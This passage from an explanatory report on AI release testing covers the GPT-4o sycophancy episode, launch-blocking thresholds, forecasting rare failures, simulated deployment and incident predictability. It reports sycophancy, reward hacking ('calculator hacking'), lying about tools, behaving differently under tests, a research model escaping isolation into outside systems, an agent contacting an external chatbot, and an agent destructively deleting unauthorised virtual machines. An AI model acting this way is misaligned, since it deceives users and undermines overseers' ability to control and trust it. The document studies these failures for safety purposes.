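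A search for contradictions cannot find a missing rule, because a missing rule has no text to contradict. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a method better suited to that problem. Models from several companies apply a set of written rules to real conversations, and people examine the models' disagreements as possible gaps in the rules instead of settling them by majority vote. The models come from different companies because related models share biases, which makes their agreement poor evidence that a rule is clear. The method needs conversations from a product already in use, so it helps more with the second version of a product than with the first.

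### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind, GPT-4o's sycophancy, came from the reward signals used in training. Checking the Model Spec would not have prevented it, because sycophancy was already against the Model Spec. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals score the model's responses during training, so its behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how it weights them.

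The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. The update also changed the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

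Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but such changes can be harmful in combination. In a made-up example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

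Suppose two changes each move a tenth of the weight to user ratings. The candid answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both. Cross and colleagues' point about weights applies here, since the main signal still discouraged sycophancy but no longer had enough weight to prevent it.

Before launch, OpenAI ran the update through offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation. The results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects like suicide and health. OpenAI also had some tests for deception and hallucination, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. It red-teamed frontier models and risky new kinds of product.

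OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Staff who knew the Model Spec well talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

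None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the launch process. The company relied on good test results over its experts' vague feeling that something was wrong.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
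| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and, late that night, changes the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

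The correction delay was about three days for the partial fix and five for the full one. This is fast compared with the decades it took to establish the harm from DDT or asbestos. OpenAI was already watching for problems, many users noticed the change, and the company could go back to the old model.

### A warning that nobody turned into a test

OpenAI's own staff had foreseen the omission and the kind of harm it could cause. They were in an ideal position to warn the company, but OpenAI failed to act. Better forecasting would have added little. The staff needed a test that could stop a launch, and they could have built one before April.

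Their prediction had been fairly general. As far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody said that this particular combination of changes would make the model sycophantic, and the testers' unease about its style was not a clear warning either. But the general prediction was enough to justify a test, which would have provided the specific warning.

OpenAI's inability to predict every issue, which it lists among its lessons, is a poor explanation of this failure. The size of the harm may have been harder to foresee. OpenAI says that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they did a year earlier, and flattery can do more damage to somebody deciding whether to stop a treatment or leave a marriage than to somebody choosing a font. The difficulty of foreseeing this harm might explain why the company gave sycophancy too little priority.

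### When a weak warning should stop a launch

Experts often feel that something is slightly off about a model that turns out to be fine. If every such feeling blocked a release, users would wait longer for many good updates. The right policy depends on how often the feeling is correct, and on how harmful it would be to release a flawed model compared with delaying a good one.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates have a serious hidden fault. Testers feel uneasy about 3 of those 5, and also about 19 of the 95 sound ones. Their unease is weak evidence of a fault, since 19 of the 22 updates they dislike are fine. But blocking all 22 would prevent three bad launches and cause 19 needless delays, which is worthwhile if a bad launch does more than about 6.3 times as much harm as a delay.

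More generally, let $p$ be the probability of a fault given everything the developer knows, $F$ the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the cost of a miss. Blocking is better on average when

$$pM > (1-p)F, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should block an update whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 9 percent. That probability is 14 percent among the updates that made testers uneasy, so the developer should block them even though each one is probably sound. It is under 3 percent among the other 78, so the developer should launch those.

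A false alarm in April 2025 would have done little harm. Users would have kept the existing version of GPT-4o for a while longer, and OpenAI went back to that version anyway. Missing the problem exposed a very large number of people to a model that could encourage their worst impulses, although OpenAI could withdraw it quickly. Withholding the update therefore looks like the better choice even without knowing how it turned out. This isn't certain, because OpenAI has not published how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that prove harmless. If they object to nearly every update, their objections are almost useless for identifying the harmful ones.

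The good A/B result should have reassured no one much. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model could be expected to do well in a short trial. Among the updates that worried testers, if users liked all 3 faulty ones but only 16 of the 19 sound ones, a good result would raise the probability of a fault from 14 to 16 percent. A test provides evidence of safety only if a faulty model would be likely to fail it.

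OpenAI describes a choice between launching the update and withholding it, but it could also have held the update for a few days to investigate what the testers had noticed. Investigating further is often the best use of a vague warning. Suppose a quick test for sycophancy would catch 2 of the 3 faulty updates and clear 17 of the 19 sound ones. If a needless delay counts as 1 unit of harm and a bad launch as 10, launching all 22 updates causes 30 units and blocking them all causes 19. Testing them all leads to one bad launch and two needless delays, or 12 units, so it is the best of the three policies if the 22 tests together add less than 7 units.

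The same rule becomes impractical when a miss would be catastrophic. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should block any update with more than a 0.1 percent probability of harm. Even the updates that testers liked would exceed that threshold, so the developer could release nothing. Developers can reasonably rely on testers' impressions only when the harm is reversible, and for anything worse they need much more accurate tests.

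### What OpenAI changed

Restoring the old model removed the behaviour but did not fix how OpenAI used feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and was changing its methods to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This was reactive revision in the strict sense. Long-term satisfaction is still only a proxy, since people may stay happy for months with a model that tells them what they want to hear.

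Most of the other changes concerned review. OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch, as it already did with other safety risks. It also committed to blocking launches based on rough measurements or expert judgement, even when A/B tests look good. In April it had done the opposite. Volunteers would try some models before their general release.

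Even with that attention, the written rules on sycophancy still had flaws. The Model Spec that OpenAI published 16 months after the rollback contained the contradiction that Xie and colleagues found over reassuring the worried parent.

### Release reviews in November 2026

By late 2026, OpenAI was reviewing its most capable models at more points. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

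During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an environment with no internet connection, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. To red-team these safeguards automatically, it has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out. OpenAI tightened the controls after a research model got past its isolation measures in July 2026 and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

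Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. One test replays records of past coding work to estimate how the model tends to behave. Internal deployment greatly increases the risk because it gives the model access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI monitors all use of frontier models at this stage.

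Before public release, OpenAI runs further alignment and safety tests, along with automated attacks on the model. For the most capable models, outside organizations also run tests, and OpenAI reviews the monitoring alerts raised during employees' use of the model. Each stage therefore provides evidence for the formal decision about the next.

Monitoring has already caught an agent doing something that isolation measures failed to prevent. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a badly configured address-lookup service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and has since set up a central system that can halt a research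 model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

People still make the final decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives an example from September 2026. The company judged that its model Astra, with suitable tools and access, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. That made Astra the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so it needed stronger safeguards.

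This process is well suited to dangers that developers have already identified and set a threshold for. In April 2025, sycophancy was a known danger without a threshold, and some harms haven't been identified at all. Outside reviewers may help with both kinds of harm if they look for different things than the staff do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will independently assess the company's models for alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

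OpenAI also wants to move towards *safety cases*, the structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks that other safety-critical industries already use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

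A safety case changes what counts as a reason to release a model. If OpenAI had required one for the GPT-4o update, its staff would have needed evidence that the model was not sycophantic, and users liking it would not have qualified. The requirement would have helped only if someone had listed sycophancy as a risk, which OpenAI's staff knew enough to do.

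## Predicting a model's behaviour in use from samples

To show that a model is not sycophantic, or that it lacks some other unwanted behaviour, testers have to examine a sample of its answers. Any sample is small compared with the use that follows. For example, no pre-launch test of the flawed GPT-4o update could have covered more than a small fraction of what ChatGPT's users would ask.

### What a clean test rules out

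Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction $p$ of conversations, and a developer examines $n$ of them, chosen at random. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$e^{-pn} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

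If 1,000 conversations contain no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same reasoning to 100,000 conversations and get an upper limit of 0.003 percent, which would mean 3,000 failures over 100 million conversations.

Rarer failures usually won't appear in the test. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears in a sample of 1 million is $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or about 10 percent. Even if it appears, someone has to spot one bad answer among a million. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10 million with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million conversations without a failure.

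The rule also assumes that the sample resembles real use and that the developer recognizes every failure in it. OpenAI's launch tests of the GPT-4o update gave no upper bound on how often the model would be sycophantic, because none of them measured sycophancy.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting failures treats all safe answers alike, although some queries are much more likely than others to get a dangerous one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference. It defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model's answer shows a specified bad behaviour. A developer can estimate this by running the same query many times, or sometimes from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. A query that the model refused in the test might produce harmful instructions once in every thousand attempts.

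Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method estimates how high these would go if there were more queries. It first converts each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The method then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

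$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. Among $n$ queries, the riskiest should be roughly a one-in-$n$ query. Setting $S = 1/n$ and solving gives its score and its probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = \exp\!\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right).$$

The straight line is an assumption about the tail of the distribution. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, allows three general tail shapes, and the line is right for only one of them.

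In a made-up example, a developer measures 1,000 queries. The fitted line gives the one-in-100 query an elicitation probability of 0.01 percent and the one-in-1,000 query 0.1 percent. These values make $a$ about −8.0 and $b$ about −22.4. For 100,000 queries, $\ln n$ is 11.5, so the score is about −1.36 and the probability is about 2 percent.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
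|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.0% |

A test that collected one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably have found no bad answers. Small probabilities also add up across queries. If the line holds, the 1,000 riskiest of the 100,000 queries together have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one bad answer, although none has more than about a 2 percent chance by itself.

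To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 questions on dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

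Some of the other forecasts must have been very far off, since the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the tail method. This matters because an underestimate can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

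The researchers also ran a smaller but more realistic test, sampling whole answers and checking whether they contained the key information. Their forecasts of whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75 percent of cases. In another experiment, they varied a model's standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points when no probability in the test had exceeded one half.

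This accuracy is useful to a developer deciding whether a failure is likely to appear a hundred times in a deployment or never. But a line through ten points depends heavily on which queries were in the test, and the experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas a popular model can receive billions of queries. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, which is doubtful when attackers learn what works. Finally, developers must specify a bad behaviour before they can measure its probability, so the method can estimate how often a known failure will occur but cannot discover an omission from the objective.

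### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has a large collection of queries that resemble real use, in its users' past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use these to estimate how an unreleased model will behave. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
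2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, including any new ones, and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of content OpenAI disallows, such as hate and help with violent crime, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done. Another model graded the replies. The researchers used only conversations from people who allowed this use,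 removed identifying information, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the results. The researchers registered a first set before release and revised it on 20 April 2026, after release but before they looked at the real rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The simulations were good at predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI's existing method uses "challenging prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave, and covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The direction was predicted correctly in 12 of them using simulation and in 7 using challenging prompts. Over all 20 categories, simulation gave the correct direction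 for 84 percent of such changes.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, such as predicting 15 cases per 100,000 when the real figure is 10. The forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which is less impressive than it sounds because a forecaster could do well just by knowing which categories are always far more common than others.

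A fairer test is whether simulation does better than assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4 it did not do so overall. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Some of the individual forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies, show why:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
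|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools very accurately, and much better than the old rate would have. But the simulation missed the rise in emotional reliance, a danger OpenAI's researchers had been studying since at least the GPT-4o episode.

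Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between the two models, which favours the old rate as a forecast. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation did better in 8. This supports simulation less than it seems to, because a developer does not know before release which categories will change. The developer can see where the simulation's forecast differs from the old rate. It differed by a factor of two or more in five categories, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in only three of them.

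Simulation estimated rates more accurately than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers corrected one error in each of their two comparisons, and the corrections made simulation look worse. Because they made these corrections after seeing the results, they do not treat this result as confirmation.

### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned a habit that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues call this *calculator hacking* and class it as reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the developer wanted. Presumably the reward signals did not distinguish real searches from pretended ones. A user who believes the model has looked something up may trust the answer more than it deserves.

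Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT conversations across these releases. Their automated audit found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1. They conclude that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release, but they ran this test afterwards. The test shows that the evidence would have been available, but not that staff would have acted on it. Calculator hacking was also easy to find, since in GPT-5.1 it was more common than any other misaligned behaviour in the study. They describe the result as limited evidence that the audit can find new problems.

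Conversations that took place long before any model had this habit could still expose it. Sheahan and Carroll replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection that users of older ChatGPT models contributed in 2023 and 2024, and GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in real use.

Even after the habit was found, its frequency was hard to predict. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a closer estimate, though still too low by a factor of about three.

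To find out what went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. A faithful simulation would have produced the same rates as real use, but the rates differed. This mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves real users. This explanation is encouraging, but they found it only after seeing the errors.

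The error also shows how heavily a release decision can rely on such forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, used an early version of the simulation and treated the results as an additional sign that very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely, especially in the most worrying categories. Calculator hacking and lying about tools then more than tripled. Neither is among the most serious kinds of misbehaviour, but the forecast was supposed to catch increases like these.

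### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

After releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI also audited about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misalignment and found none. The researchers had calculated in advance that a new kind would need to have a frequency of at least 0.00286 percent, or about one in 35,000, for such a search to be informative.

This is nearly seven times the $3/n$ bound for a sample of that size, because the researchers assumed that an auditor would be certain to notice a new pattern only if it appeared at least ten times, rather than once. They also assumed that there were at most ten new patterns to find. A pattern at the threshold rate would appear 20 times on average and has about a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such patterns, the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times, and so could be missed, is at most 5 percent.

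The calculation is sound if the audit detects everything that appears ten times, but the evidence for that is its detection of calculator hacking, which was far more common. A new kind of misbehaviour just below the threshold could also occur almost 3,000 times in 100 million conversations without contradicting the result. Because these conversations took place after release, the search could only check that nothing had been missed, and could not have prevented any harm they contained.

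### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

Even a large sample can mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. Recognizing a test is called *evaluation awareness*. OpenAI found that its o3 model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a situation looked like an alignment test, and that this affected how often it misbehaved. OpenAI also uses the broader term *metagaming* for reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored, whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it expects to be monitored may behave badly when it believes it isn't.

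Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in ordinary tests, simulations and real use. They gave complete records to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the ordinary tests as tests, depending on the type, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, made the tests easy to identify. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved homework or users trying out what the model could do.

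In 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples from alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in such a test, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. Metagaming appeared in its reasoning in 62 to 76 percent of the alignment-test samples and 0.12 percent of real conversations. In the simulations, both rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

These results are strong for ordinary chat, and they remove one reason for a model to behave better in the simulation than in use. A model could still treat a few conversations as suspicious, though, and misbehaviour might matter most in those. Two of the three measures also count only what the model writes down. During o3's later training, metagaming in one test fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become better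 motivated or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

The forecasts have the same weakness, because the graders read the model's reasoning to decide whether it was being deceptive. OpenAI reports that its model Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model's reasoning reveals less, the simulation and the later check could both miss the same deception and appear to agree.

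### Tools and uses that past conversations lack

Simulation is hardest when the model acts as well as talks. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, using the newer GPT-5.5 to replay work done by GPT-5.4. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. With no extra help for the imitator, the judge picked the simulation 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, almost the same as guessing, when the imitator could consult the original record, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only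 versions of network services.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that simulations of staff coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to. When OpenAI monitored real use inside the company, it saw a rise of similar size. In one real case, a user authorized the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that such behaviour remained rare and advising users to supervise long coding tasks. For Astra, OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for Sol.

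Few forecasts for ordinary chat have been tested so far. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. When it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, it found no calculator hacking and no new kinds of misalignment.

All these simulations start from requests people made to an earlier model. Arithmetic questions were enough to expose calculator hacking because people had always asked them and the model already had a browser. But if a new model can make payments, old conversations will contain few requests to pay anyone, and replaying more of them won't help. The same is true when people find new uses for an existing ability, as they did when they began asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Sheahan and Carroll saw a version of this problem with WildChat, whose conversations rarely involve tools. Their forecasts were reasonable for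 ordinary chat, but the errors were about 37 times larger in the categories most closely tied to agentic work.

Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict the incidents that occurred during security testing in 2026. Anthropic says that building alignment tests that represent real use is an open research problem.

The way people use a model also changes while the model stays the same. In the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. They suggest using the most recent conversations available.

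Even a perfect sample of conversations would miss some harms, because the simulation produces one reply and the graders judge only that reply. For example, a reply that slightly encourages someone's dependence on the model can look harmless by itself. But early experiments with longer simulations did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Developers can collect some of the requests missing from an older model's records by first releasing the new model to a few people. For its GPT-5.6 Sol coding forecasts, OpenAI took some starting points from its staff's work with a nearly finished version of that model. Those records could include requests that nobody would have made of GPT-5.5, but OpenAI could collect them only by letting people use the new model before the forecast was complete.

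## How often omissions could have been foreseen

How hard a developer should look for omissions before release depends partly on how many can be foreseen. If people could have predicted most of the omissions that went on to cause harm, better forecasting could in principle prevent most of the damage. The fewer they could have predicted, the more useful general caution and fast correction would be by comparison. Nobody has established what share was predictable, and the existing figures vary enormously with what researchers chose to count.

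### What the rate would measure

The obvious measure is the fraction of omissions that caused harm over some period that somebody foresaw, or the fraction that were foreseeable. GPT-4o's sycophancy counts as both, because OpenAI's staff had foreseen it. Calculator hacking arguably counts only as foreseeable, since a simulation could have exposed it. Estimating the foreseen share depends on finding old records. The foreseeable share is harder to estimate because it requires judging what a reasonable search would have found, and the people judging usually already know about the omission.

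Both shares depend on how broadly one describes the harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) describes a case from November 2024, when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Anybody could have predicted that a search engine would eventually harm someone, but even Google's own engineers might not have been able to predict a loss of that size, to those outlets, in that month. Useful predictions fall between these extremes, and a sensible standard is whether they are specific enough to suggest a test. "AI may cause harm" is too vague to meet that standard, but "Ranking changes may hurt small publishers" meets it because Google could compare traffic to small and large publishers during a limited trial.

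Whether an omission could have been foreseen also depends on who was in a position to foresee it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed children or plausibly could have. The harms occurred more often alongside poor deployment, poor governance or misuse of a system than alongside defects in the model. At one school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The detector's maker could easily have predicted false alarms, but this one became serious because nobody had to confirm it before armed police responded, which the school was better placed than the maker to foresee. The overall pattern is tentative because the coders agreed only moderately about which kind of failure each incident involved.

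Even if everyone settled these questions, counting incidents would still give the wrong answer, because a harm that developers foresee and prevent never becomes an incident. Suppose people foresee a fraction $f$ of harmful omissions, and developers prevent a fraction $a$ of the ones people foresee. Among the harms that still happen, the share that somebody foresaw is

$$\frac{f(1-a)}{1-fa}.$$

If people foresee 80 out of 100 omissions and developers correct 72 of those before they cause harm, 28 harmful omissions remain. People foresaw only 8 of those 28, so an estimate based on incident records would put the share foreseen at 29 percent, when the true share is 80 percent. The more warnings developers act on, the less predictable the remaining incidents look. The records would show the true share only if developers ignored every warning.

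### What companies had told their investors

Allmendinger and colleagues made the largest comparison so far between AI incidents and earlier warnings. They took the warnings from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which registered companies must disclose their *material* risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into 24 types, such as discrimination and security vulnerabilities. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of both.

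For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. In 44.8 percent of these, at least one company had disclosed the type of risk involved beforehand. In 5.2 percent, a company disclosed it only afterwards, and in 50.0 percent no company disclosed it at either time.

These percentages depend on the choice of 24 types. The researchers repeated the comparison with seven broad areas of risk, and then again counting any mention of harm from AI as a warning. They also checked how closely the warnings fitted the harm in 94 incidents whose risk type a company had disclosed both before and after the incident. One AI coder found a passage about the same kind of system or use for 46 of these incidents, and another found one for 51. Most of the others matched only a general statement, such as Microsoft's remark that "AI algorithms may be flawed", which counted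 as a warning that its Bing chatbot would make things up. If those 94 incidents are representative, companies had given a specific warning before 22 to 24 percent of all the incidents.

| What counts as a warning | Incidents with a warning beforehand | System failures with no warning before or after | Social harms with no warning before or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same harm, same kind of system | about 22–24% | not measured | not measured |
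| Same type of risk, out of 24 | 44.8% | 33% | 98% |
| Same area of risk, out of 7 | 52.8% | 33% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 71.1% | 20% | 33% |

A reader could accurately quote the study's 71 percent figure to argue that AI harms are mostly predictable, or its 22 percent figure to argue that they are mostly unpredictable.

The contrast between kinds of harm is more reliable. *System failures* here are cases where a system makes errors, breaks down or is attacked. *Social harms* are damage to the information ecosystem, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. When risks were sorted into 24 types, companies had disclosed the risk beforehand for 62 percent of system failures and 1 percent of social harms. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet, which owns Google, had disclosed the risk type for 66 percent of its system failures and none of its social harms.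 When the researchers randomly shuffled risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, the rates were 54 percent for system failures and 29 percent for social harms, so chance does not explain a figure as low as 1 percent. Using the broader areas narrows the gap mainly because they combine different harms. A company that had warned of inaccurate chatbot answers would then count as having warned about damage to the information ecosystem.

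A company's failure to mention a risk in its filings is poor evidence that it didn't foresee the harm, because companies also leave out harms that have already happened. After the 1,049 incidents that had no earlier warning, the company's next report still did not mention that type of risk in 91 percent of cases, even though the harm was public by then. Companies may have other reasons for leaving a harm out. It can be too small to matter to Alphabet's investors, for example, and a harm spread across a whole society rarely gives any individual grounds to sue. The filings therefore don't support the conclusion that companies foresee technical failures but not social ones.

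A company can also disclose a risk without having foreseen anything in particular. At the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, 13 percent of the companies mentioned any harm from AI in their filings. By the third quarter of 2026, 57 percent did. Companies started disclosing a new type of risk on 972 occasions, 94 percent of them in 2023 or later. Only 6 percent of the 972 came within a year of an incident of the same type at that company. The people who write the filings probably added risks that everyone was talking about, since the companies are unlikely to have all become better at predicting their own systems' failures at the same moment. An engineer choosing a reward signal may never have read the filings.

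The data have three other limitations as evidence about omissions. The incidents include attacks, such as one in which hackers persuaded Meta's support chatbot to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts, and an incomplete objective may have had little to do with those. The study leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The study also can't count harms that were prevented. Even if developers really had foreseen 45 percent of the harms that happened, the foreseen share of all harmful omissions would be 62 percent if they had prevented half of those they foresaw, and 89 percent if they had prevented nine in ten.

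### Asking people before they know the answer

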